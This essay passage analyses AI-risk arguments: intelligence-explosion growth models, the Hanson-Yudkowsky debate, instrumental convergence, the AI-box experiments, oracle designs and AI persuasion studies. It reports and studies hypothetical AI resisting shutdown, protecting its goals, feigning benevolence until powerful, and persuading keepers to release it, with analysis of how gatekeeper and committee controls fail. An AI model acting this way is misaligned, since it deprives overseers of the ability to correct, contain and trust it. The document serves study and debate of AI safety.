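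He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain in ability takes so much more effort than the last that progress stalls, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the world's research and the economy grows faster, but no single system matters much. In an "intelligence explosion", one system gets ahead of everyone else. It rewrites its own software, or buys or steals computing power, and then works out how proteins fold. It emails orders for biological molecules to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the molecules to build molecular machinery and faster processors.

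Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion was human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence had not become exponentially harder to find. Humans also invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, and an AI could do both. He admitted that this short version of the argument was badly oversimplified. Human evolution is evidence about how hard it was for natural selection to find intelligence, but engineers may run out of easy improvements earlier or later than natural selection did. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues that good human programmers, such as the games developer John Carmack, quickly got close to the best performance that each new generation of hardware allowed. If that is typical,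 an AI rewriting its own code would have less to gain than Yudkowsky thought.

The institute had made a simpler case three years earlier. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) expected software to be the bottleneck, so by the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be enough spare computers to run many fast copies of it. This prediction has held up poorly, because AI companies have used more computing power at every step and buy chips about as fast as manufacturers can make them.

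### What the growth rate depends on

A small model shows why people who agree about self-improvement can expect very different futures. Let I be an AI's ability, and suppose that it improves at the rate

dI/dt = c × Iᵏ

where c sets the speed at the start and k measures how much ability helps with further improvement. If k is 0.5, a system with four times the ability adds to its ability twice as fast. If k is 2, it does so sixteen times as fast. The table starts with I = 1 and c = 0.1 a year, so ability begins by growing at 10 per cent a year in every case.

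| | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ability after 5 years | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Ability after 9 years | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| Ability after 9.9 years | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| Time for the first doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5 years |
| Time for the second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
| Time for the third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 1.25 years |

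When k is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When k is exactly 1, ability grows like money at a fixed rate of interest. When k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with k = 2 ability becomes infinite after ten years. Nobody expects literally infinite ability, since some resource would run out first. The claim is that real progress might follow the curve for long enough to matter. After five years the three cases are still close together, and someone with imperfect measurements might not know which case they were in.

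*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains what k consists of in a model that economists use for research. Here the quantity that grows is an AI's efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The exponent is

k = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra progress comes from having more researchers at once and β measures how much harder ideas get to find. Suppose that twice as many AI researchers produce 1.5 times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run. If it also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, so that a given amount of research yields a third less percentage growth, the two effects cancel (1.5 × 2/3 = 1) and k is 1. If the yield falls by less than a third, k is above 1.

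Finding k would therefore require measuring both effects in AI research itself. Doubling times are easier to observe but less informative. In the simple model, each doubling takes 2^(1−k) times as long as the one before, but only while computing power and human effort stay constant. Companies keep adding chips and staff, which could speed up progress even if k were well below 1.

The equation also assumes that improvements take effect immediately, but someone has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that computers would take over the research needed to make computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. This requires the time per round to keep shrinking towards zero.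 If every round takes at least a month, ability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains.

Even if each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, developers may still have little chance to intervene. If ability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of current ability, it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million in five rounds. Developers would have several chances to stop if each round took a month, but might have almost none if it took a day.

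### Is intelligence a quantity?

The growth model treats ability as a single number, so Pinker's 2026 objection to treating intelligence as a single quantity applies to it directly.

Alexander supports his reply to Pinker with measurements. AI models that are better at translating also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and he cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in models' test scores. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper that "proves" machines can never be bigger than people, because a thing can be tall but thin, or long but flat. Despite that argument, a cruise ship is bigger than a person. Today's systems are uneven, he says, but if all their abilities keep rising, even their weakest ability will eventually pass the human level.

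Knowing that one system is more intelligent than another isn't enough to apply the growth model, which requires a numerical scale. Chess programs, for example, have gained Elo rating points at a roughly steady pace. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. So k is 0 on the Elo scale and 1 on the odds scale, and nobody has shown which kind of scale suits intelligence in general. A claim that "k is above 1" means little without a definition of I. A more practical quantity is the time between systems that people can supervise and systems that they can't, which doesn't depend on how intelligence is measured.

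Pinker's point about experiments is relevant to how fast intelligence could grow. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, an older list of objections, includes the similar objection that intelligence needs experience, which limits how fast it can grow. Experiments that take months would set a minimum length for each round of improvement. They would not prevent a superintelligence but would make a very sudden one less likely.

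### Goals that serve almost any purpose

The other half of the warning is about what a powerful system would try to do. Yudkowsky had argued that a machine can be intelligent and still have a worthless goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, Omohundro explained why even a harmless-sounding goal might bring a machine into conflict with people.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. He argued that the robot would also try to improve itself, because better software would help it play better. Hiding its code would not stop it for long, because a sufficiently intelligent robot would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If its makers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it could build another machine to do the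 forbidden work.

Omohundro also tried to explain why advanced systems would have consistent goals. Someone with inconsistent preferences, who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, will drive in circles and waste petrol. Competitors can exploit such inconsistencies, and a system that examines itself will try to remove them. He thought it would come to maximise expected utility, which means giving every outcome a score, weighting the scores by probability and choosing the action with the highest average. It would then protect the scores from change, as Yudkowsky also expected.

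Bostrom gave a more general version of the argument in 2012, now known as instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with many other goals. In Yudkowsky's summary, most possible goals will lead an agent to want resources such as matter and energy, and to avoid changes to its goals. In full, the argument needs at least five premises.

1. The system chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing those results with a goal.
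2. The goal concerns what happens in the world over a long time, so the future matters to the system.
3. For almost any such goal, the system will do better if it stays on, keeps the goal, becomes more capable and gains resources.
4. The system understands itself and its surroundings well enough to work this out.
5. Neither the rest of its goal nor the people around it make these steps cost more than they gain.

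It follows that the system will try to take these steps, even if people object.

These premises cover fewer systems than Omohundro suggested. He told his audience that it made no difference whether a system used neural networks, theorem provers or anything else they had discussed, as long as it was powerful enough and pursued a goal. But the chess program Stockfish would not resist being switched off however well it played, because it evaluates only positions on a board and has no representation of the switch. Staying on until tomorrow would not help a translation program that treats each sentence as a separate task. An AI that has to run a business profitably for ten years fits the premises much better.

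Omohundro allowed exceptions, though he thought most of them odd. A system might delete part of its goal to save memory, or give itself a desire for revenge to deter attacks. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* adds another exception for goals that directly limit a system, such as using as few resources as possible.

The argument about consistency is also weaker than it looks, because consistency does not force a system to put its future success above its instructions. A system that always prefers to stop when its operator tells it to will miss some chances to play chess, but its preferences need not be circular. Omohundro writes in his abstract that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He is probably best read as showing that a designer has to deal with the drives, while leaving open how hard that would be.

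Fast self-improvement and instrumental goals are much more worrying together than apart. People can fix a weak system that resists correction. But Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, since people would destroy it if it showed its real aims. Its makers would then learn very little from seeing it pass a test. If a Friendly AI and a hostile one are equally likely to pass, then by Bayes' theorem a pass doesn't change the probability that the AI is Friendly.

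If AIs become more capable slowly, some will probably resist correction before they are good at it, and their makers can learn from the clumsy attempts. There may be no such period if AIs improve suddenly. This is why Yudkowsky cared so much about the speed of self-improvement, and why his most important early critic concentrated on it.

### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how quickly an AI's abilities would grow. The institute later collected their posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a sudden rise in an AI's ability.

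Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks for investment. It plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make still better ones, and keep the results to itself until it can undercut nearly every industry on Earth. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had been large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy much.

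Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could have improved its way to dominance, this one should have, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few brilliant insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that even travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart's success.

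Yudkowsky replied that human brains really had taken over the world. He cared about how quickly a project's output becomes part of the project. A computer mouse makes a programmer's work easier without giving the programmer a better brain, whereas a better AI does the next round of research itself. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would build up a greater advantage than human teams with good tools.

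Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on many of the factors that determine how far ahead a winner gets. Large differences in resources increase the gap, and so does a design that depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks and shared standards reduce it, because competitors can copy whatever works. Hanson thought information had come to leak more easily over time, and expected the gains from AI to spread across many firms. He also expected much of the progress to come from accumulated content, which firms could trade, while Yudkowsky expected it to come from better general algorithms.

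| Where they differed | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Record to October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who leads? | Many firms, fairly close together | One project, far ahead | Several companies within months of each other: Hanson closer |
| What drives progress? | A large stock of content and many small improvements | Better general algorithms | General learning methods applied to vast amounts of human writing: both partly right |
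| Do AIs trade skills? | Yes, systems exchange content | A leading system makes its own | Developers share methods and some whole models, but rarely swap single skills: mixed |
| What comes first? | Probably computer emulations of human brains | AI that people design | AI that people design: Yudkowsky |
| What happens once AIs can replace researchers? | The world economy doubles every month to a year | One system outgrows everyone else before people can react | Not yet tested |

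So far, Hanson has predicted the course of AI development better than Yudkowsky. Rival companies copied one another quickly, and no project has come close to taking over the world. The importance of human writing in training AI also supports Hanson's view. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to be free of many human errors, but *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* points out that systems trained on human thought reproduce them.

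A handful of companies now produce the leading models, using general methods that work across translation, programming and mathematics. This is not quite a world of many firms trading content. In 2013, Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be predicting that no single agent would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered everyday knowledge by hand, but learning from text turned out to work far better.

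The last row of the table matters most for the risk of extinction, and Hanson's lead in the other rows is weaker evidence about it than it might seem. Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens after a threshold, and both men would expect ten years of steady progress below it. That progress has still given the world many more warnings and partial successes than it would have had if AI had risen suddenly out of an obscure laboratory.

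### Evidence from AI research in 2026

For a long time the evidence was against self-improvement of any kind. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, noted that researchers had tried and failed for half a century to build a system that could learn and improve itself indefinitely. Critics called the hope of building one the "bootstrap fallacy".

AI systems now help with AI research. They have found better methods for training neural networks and a faster way to multiply matrices, and they help write the code for new systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes these as minor examples of partial automation. Leading AI companies increasingly talk about having each system do much of the work of designing the next one.

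Handing more of the work to AI may not speed it up by much. If an AI writes the code but people still have to choose the questions, wait for the experiments and check the results, those steps limit how fast the work can go. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI doing a growing share of the work does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. The improvements from one cycle have to increase the capacity for improvement in the next. A company's researchers, AI agents and computers could form this loop together, without the single self-rewriting AI that Yudkowsky had pictured.

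*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a stricter test. Each system has to help build one that is better at making improvements, so that the next step of similar size takes less effort, or the same effort produces a bigger step. This has to keep happening from one system to the next. A company could release better models every month and still fail this test if each improvement took more work than the last and the company kept up only by adding workers and computers.

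*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to estimate the strength of the loop. It represents AI progress as a network of feedback loops and multiplies together the elasticities in each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1 per cent change in another. As an invented example, suppose a 1 per cent gain in ability raises research output by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in research output raises ability by 0.5 per cent. The product is 0.4, so each gain in ability leads to a further gain only 40 per cent as large, and the effect dies away.

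Their rough calculation with existing data suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but are getting stronger. This is evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun by September 2026, but it provides little reassurance about later years. They also allow that AI systems may get better at the narrow tasks in AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work, which is close to Pinker's worry about treating intelligence as one thing. Because the calculation relies on uncertain estimates of the key quantities, they list measurements that AI companies could take and publish.

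## The confinement argument and the AI-box experiments

Many people who heard Yudkowsky's warnings suggested running the machine on a sealed computer, with no link to the outside world except a text channel to its builders, who would release it only when they were sure it was safe. If this worked, people would have more than one chance after all, because they could discover that a machine had the wrong goal while it was still harmless, switch it off and build another.

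Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, answered with a short dialogue he posted to the Extropians list on 6 July. One speaker proposes the sealed computer, or "box". The other replies that the box might hold a machine less intelligent than a person, but that a "transhuman" machine, one more intelligent than any person, would persuade its keepers to let it out, however good the locks were. The first speaker insists he could always say no. The second then offers to play the machine in a private chat room for at least two hours, and to pay him $10 if he holds out.

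Yudkowsky had by then played this game against two people, and both had let him out.

### Three premises and two conclusions

The confinement argument has three main premises.

1. For almost any person, some message would persuade them to release the machine.
2. A superintelligence could find that message.
3. Somebody has to read what the machine writes, or the machine is useless.

It follows that a superintelligence will escape if it tries to, as long as the people who read its output can release it or influence someone who can. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals suggests that it would try. Its keepers have more control over who can release it than over whether it tries to escape.

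Yudkowsky defends the first premise by arguing that people who cannot think of any argument that would change their minds have only searched and not yet found one. He is right that their confidence is poor evidence that no such argument exists, but their failed search isn't evidence that one does. The premise is plausible because there are so many possible messages, though none will persuade someone who has stopped reading. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 strings of 100 words, and nobody has read more than a tiny fraction of them.

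The second premise requires the machine to know a lot about people. Colin Hales, another member of the list, suggested that a machine that understood its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, but expected people to propose teaching the machine about the world before sealing it in. Language models fit that description quite well, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone talks to them. They would still know little about a particular jailer at first and would have to learn about that person from the conversation.

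The third premise is a matter of degree. If the keepers allow the machine only yes-or-no answers, thirty answers can form about a billion different sequences (2^30), which is fewer than the number of different messages it could write in one sentence. A narrow channel makes persuasion much harder but also makes the machine less useful. It follows that keepers have to trade safety against usefulness, but not that every useful channel is wide enough for an escape.

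People use the argument to support two different conclusions. The strong claim is that a superintelligence can take over a person's mind through text alone, so nearly any keeper would let it out. The weak claim is that some keeper will eventually let it out, because keepers are human and the machine can keep trying. The weak claim doesn't require extraordinary persuasion, since a bored or lonely employee might be enough. The risk it describes is also much easier to reduce, by hiring more keepers or by giving the power to release the machine to someone who never talks to it. If the strong claim is true, hiring more keepers wouldn't help, because the machine could take over their minds too.

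### How the game works

In an AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release it. Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. The players had agreed on only two rules, that they would talk for at least two hours and that neither would reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, and says he had voluntarily followed the AI player's part of it in both games.

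Under the protocol on Yudkowsky's website, the gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up. Otherwise, gatekeepers may resist however they like, including by arguing badly, ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character. The AI player may lie, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The only real money at stake is a sum the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. A release counts only if the gatekeeper means it, so tricking someone into typing the words is not enough. The gatekeeper settles any dispute about the rules.

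The rules differ from real confinement in ways that favour each side.

| Rule or condition | Which player it helps | How real confinement could differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI | AI | A laboratory could require several people to agree |
| The gatekeeper cannot consult friends, and a request for a week to think just moves the story on by a week | AI | Keepers could take advice and sleep on it |
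| The AI player supplies the result of any test the gatekeeper runs | AI | Keepers could run tests on computers that the machine does not control |
| A human plays the AI, usually for a few hours | Gatekeeper | A superintelligence might have years |
| An escape by trickery does not count | Gatekeeper | A real machine needs only to get out |

In one AI-box experiment, a LessWrong user who played the AI lost under the rules after more than two hours, because the gatekeeper never agreed to let the AI out. But by then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and released nanobots the AI had designed into the atmosphere.

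Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be fair. He thought that if one side had no chance of winning, that would be a legitimate answer to the question. His policy was to accept only players who recommended keeping a transhuman AI in a box and who said they could not imagine how it would persuade them to let it out.

### Who got out

Russell and McFadzean both released the AI, giving up $10 and $20. Yudkowsky then played three more games, which he described six years later in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (Yudkowsky, 2008). By his account, people had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to release the AI. They seemed curious rather than sincerely convinced that no machine could persuade them, so they did not really meet his conditions for playing, but the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, won the first game and lost the next two.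 He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Other people went on playing. The best-documented series is by a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as gatekeeper, when the other player conceded, and once as the AI, against a user called SoundLogic, who soon had second thoughts about the release. Tuxedage then lost two more games as the AI and won another, for a total of two releases in five games in that role.

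| Player in the AI role | Games | Releases | Money at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20, lost by a gatekeeper who released the AI |
| Yudkowsky, by 2008 | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars, paid by a gatekeeper who released the AI |
| Tuxedage, from 2013 | 5 | 2 | In two of the defeats, $300 to play, rising to $750 on release |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | None |

Ra's gatekeeper, Datawitch, described the last of these games in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. The two lived together and played for about four hours from separate rooms. Before the game, Datawitch was certain of winning.

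Other games are less well known. *AI Box Log* reproduces the conversation from a game in which the AI was not let out. Several LessWrong users say they won easily as gatekeepers. Some people recall a 2002 series, run by another SL4 member, in which nearly every gatekeeper let the AI out, but the most detailed account comes from someone who warned that their memory was very unreliable. Tuxedage believed in 2013 that many games had been played and that the AI had rarely won.

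Nobody can calculate a success rate from this record. Everyone expects the gatekeeper to win, so gatekeepers who do win have less reason to write about it than those who lose. One commenter on Datawitch's post admitted to having won as gatekeeper and never reported it.

### How much the games prove

People had told Yudkowsky that they could not imagine anything a transhuman AI could say that would persuade them. He told the Extropians list that he had run the games to show they were wrong. The games are fairly good evidence on this narrow point. If a human can sometimes persuade a gatekeeper in an evening, a gatekeeper's inability to imagine being persuaded is no protection.

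People on both sides of the game predicted the results badly. Before playing Tuxedage, a gatekeeper named Alexei gave himself a 2 per cent chance of losing, and a second, anonymous gatekeeper put his own at less than 1 per cent. Both won, but afterwards both thought that it had been close and that Tuxedage would beat an average person most of the time. Tuxedage had expected to win the two games with probabilities of 90 and 85 per cent. If those figures were right and the games were independent, the chance of losing both was 1.5 per cent (0.10 × 0.15).

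The games are much weaker evidence for the strong claim. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the secrecy is a large part of the problem. He kept the transcripts private because he did not want readers to see what had worked and decide that it would not have worked on them. That worry is reasonable, since an argument aimed at one person may not persuade another. But the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would matter in a real laboratory. A gatekeeper might, for example, have agreed to say that the AI got out so that people would take the danger more seriously, though Yudkowsky denies using any such trick.

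A reader who starts out very sceptical should learn little from an AI-box game whose transcript is secret. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the reader thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a determined gatekeeper would really give in, and 1 chance in 100 that the players would report a release that was not genuine. The false explanation is then ten times as likely as the true one, so by Bayes' theorem a reported release has only about a 9 per cent chance of being genuine. If a published transcript cut the chance of a false report to 1 in 10,000, the chance that the release was genuine would rise to about 91 per cent.

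There are still some reasons to trust the players. Yudkowsky reported his own two defeats, which he would have had little reason to do if he were inventing victories. In two of Tuxedage's games, somebody else read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. A commenter on Datawitch's post suggested extending this practice by having a trusted outsider read each transcript and answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe. This would address most of the suspicion without making the private conversations public.

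Even if every game was genuine, the gatekeepers may not have been trying very hard. Hal Finney (2002), a member of the Extropians list, was impressed by the first two results but asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they gave in, and why they had wanted to keep the AI in the box at all. He proposed that other people question each gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his website but does not say that he ever used it.

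The stakes may have mattered too. Yudkowsky won both of the games played for small sums but only one of the three played for thousands of dollars. The gatekeeper in that win was Carl Shulman, who later wrote about AI risk with him. Shulman said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky would do it. Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win, and he continued to support putting AIs in boxes.

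Shulman's explanation is plausible, but five games are too few to establish it. If the stakes made no difference and the three releases fell at random among the five games, both small-stakes games would end in release 30 per cent of the time. Real stakes could also make release either less or more likely, because a real keeper would have far more to fear from a mistake but far more to gain if the machine turned out to be friendly and could cure diseases.

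One commenter on Datawitch's post was willing to bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times those amounts, that nobody could make him release the AI, though he predicted that nobody would accept. A player in the AI role would break even on that bet by winning one game in eleven. Tuxedage's record suggests that a skilled player should be tempted, unless people who stake $10,000 are much harder to persuade than people who stake a few hundred.

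Everyone in these games was a volunteer, and many already thought a real superintelligence could persuade them. Alexei put the probability at 99 per cent before he played. A proper study would recruit ordinary people and AI engineers, pay them enough to care and publish every result. The user Arenamontanus made a similar complaint in *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion started by Byzantine Laser on a role-playing game's forum. He added that the people best placed to run such a study had already convinced themselves and preferred to spend their time on other things.

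### Many attempts and many keepers

A very good keeper may still not be good enough if the machine can keep trying. Suppose a keeper refuses 99 per cent of the time and the machine makes two attempts on each of 250 working days. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the keeper holds out all year is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.7 per cent. The machine would probably be out within 69 attempts, which is seven weeks.

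Independence means that the result of one attempt gives no information about the next, which is doubtful for people. Suppose instead that 99 keepers in 100 never give in and the hundredth gives in when first asked. A keeper chosen at random still has a 99 per cent chance of refusing the first attempt, but now also has a 99 per cent chance of lasting the year. A machine that learns from each refusal, however, might do better as the year goes on, which could lower the keeper's chance of lasting the year below 0.7 per cent. The calculation is a reason to take the weak claim seriously, but real keepers could be anywhere between these extremes.

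The obvious remedy is to have more than one keeper, and Anders Sandberg (2002) proposed a committee two days after Yudkowsky's post. Suppose the machine has a 10 per cent chance of persuading each of three keepers, and all three must agree to a release. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them give way is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. A single keeper of this quality would probably give way within 7 attempts. Three of them would probably hold out for nearly 700, provided that the machine has to persuade all three in the same attempt.

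This calculation assumes that the keepers have different weaknesses. If the same message works on all three or on none, the chance of release is back to 10 per cent, the same as with one keeper. Colleagues who took the same training course and eat lunch together are unlikely to be fully independent, and one of them might also help persuade the others.

The strong claim weakens the case for committees more than any of this does. If a superintelligence could persuade each keeper 99 per cent of the time, three independent keepers would all give way 97 per cent of the time. The value of a committee depends on how persuasive the machine is, and experiments with a human playing the machine cannot settle that. Yudkowsky suggested several committee games for people to try, including one in which any keeper could physically release the AI but only the whole group had the right to. He said he did not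 have time to run them himself.

Prisons are the closest thing to a large experiment on whether captives can talk their guards into releasing them. Arenamontanus pointed out on the games forum that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out by persuading a guard. He thought this was because prisons rely on a system that punishes disloyal guards, checks one person's decisions against another's, and puts several guards between a cell and the street. Other users noted that psychologists regularly talk to prisoners without having the keys to their cells. Someone could likewise read the machine's answers without having the power to release it.

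The comparison is good evidence that a well-run institution can hold people about as intelligent as their guards, but it offers little evidence about a prisoner far more intelligent than the whole staff. Guards know most of the ways prisoners try to escape because other people have tried them. Arenamontanus compared planning for a superintelligence to chimpanzees building a trap for humans that blocks only the escapes chimpanzees can think of.

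### A world with nothing outside it

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, considered a more thorough kind of box in a 2009 talk. He expected that people would probably first create superhuman intelligence by simulated evolution, in which programs compete and reproduce with variations inside a computer. Programming it directly seemed really hard to him, and he did not think copying human brains would lead much further. According to The New Atlantis, he also doubted that designers could make such minds safe by limiting them in advance, because their behaviour would be so hard to predict. The remaining option was to keep controlling them from outside.

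*The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, describes Chalmers's idea of creating AIs inside a simulated world and watching what happens. The AIs would be allowed "no red pills", a reference to the film *The Matrix*, in which a red pill reveals to someone that their world is a simulation. An AI that believed the simulation was all of reality would have no reason to plan an escape and would know of nobody outside to persuade.

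The confinement argument assumes that the machine wants to get out. A text-channel box leaves that desire in place, while a simulated world that the machine takes for real is meant to remove it. But this depends on keeping a superintelligence from learning that its world is simulated, and *Creating Friendly AI* had already ruled out safety methods of this kind. The simulation might contain shortcuts or errors that a good enough physicist inside it would notice.

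The watchers gain nothing from building the simulation unless they look inside to learn what the AIs have invented. But looking lets information out, and an AI that suspects it is being watched can choose what the watchers see. The third premise therefore applies to the perfectly sealed world as well as to the box. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) was less hopeful than he had been in the talk, and thought that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

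### A machine that only answers questions

A more practical proposal is to build an "oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions. Bostrom suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine the idea at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They treat physical isolation as one precaution among several, and also consider the risk that the oracle will manipulate the people who question it. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an AI that acts freely but could still be dangerous.

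The safety of an oracle depends largely on what people ask it. Someone who asks for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can check the answer with a single multiplication, however persuasive or dishonest the oracle is. Someone who asks for a cure for cancer may get a design that no human fully understands, and then has to decide whether to build it. The oracle can then affect the world through the people who follow its advice, even if nobody opens the box. Keepers could limit an oracle to questions with answers that are easy to check, but many of the questions people most want to ask have answers that are hard to check.

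Another precaution in the paper is called utility indifference. It tries to remove the machine's preference about some event, such as its keepers switching it off, by paying it exact compensation. Suppose an oracle expects a score of 80 if it keeps running and 30 if its keepers switch it off. It then has a reason to stop them. If its designers add 50 points to its score whenever the keepers switch it off, it expects 80 either way and gains nothing by interfering. In general, the compensation is

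C = E(U | on) − E(U | off),

where E(U | on) is the score that the oracle expects if it keeps running and E(U | off) is the score it expects if it does not.

This answers one part of Omohundro's argument, since protecting its score would no longer give the machine a reason to resist being switched off. But it requires the designers to know how the machine scores outcomes and to be able to add to that score precisely. It also leaves the machine with no reason to keep the off switch working, so it would not avoid an otherwise useful plan that happened to disconnect the switch.

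Some critics doubt that an oracle could be as passive as it sounds. To answer a question well, it has to select a correct belief from a huge number of incorrect ones, and Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* records the objection that this is already optimising for a goal. The objection alone does not rule out a passive oracle, because the oracle's goal might concern only the question it was asked, as the chess engine Stockfish's goal concerns only the board.

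An oracle is more dangerous if its designers reward it for predictions that come true. If asked for a share's price tomorrow, it could choose a figure that would become correct because traders acted on it. It would then be influencing the world to improve its score, even though it had only answered a question. Designers might avoid this by scoring it on predictions that nobody reads until the event is over, but they would get fewer useful predictions.

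All these proposals assume that builders would want to keep a powerful machine isolated. In 2002 that seemed safe to assume of anyone who took the danger seriously, but commercial developers have had good reasons to do the opposite. Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google gave their chatbots access to the internet within months of launching them. A commenter on the post replied that companies still test a model before releasing it, partly by having employees read what it writes and decide whether it is safe. Those employees can consult colleagues and have more than two hours to decide, but they work for a company that wants to sell the product.

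## What persuasion studies and real breaches show about confinement

When Yudkowsky played the AI-box games in 2002, a person had to play the AI because no machine could hold a serious conversation. Researchers have since tested real AI systems against skilled human persuaders. In 2026, several AI systems attacked outside organisations while their developers or a government institute were testing them.

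### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial AI models with the most persuasive people the researchers could recruit. Its four preregistered experiments involved 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner without revealing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

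The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for another eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, in points | How much further AI moved it |
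| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. The researchers' best estimate is that none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was as persuasive as the average AI.

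Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed minds more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very bad at noticing false ones. In earlier experiments, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg also found that an AI persuades best by supplying information.

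The AI models in these experiments used a cruder method than the superintelligence Yudkowsky had imagined, which would find the particular message that worked on a particular person. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. This may still work partly as a search for the right message, since a person who hears 37 claims is more likely to hear one that appeals to them.

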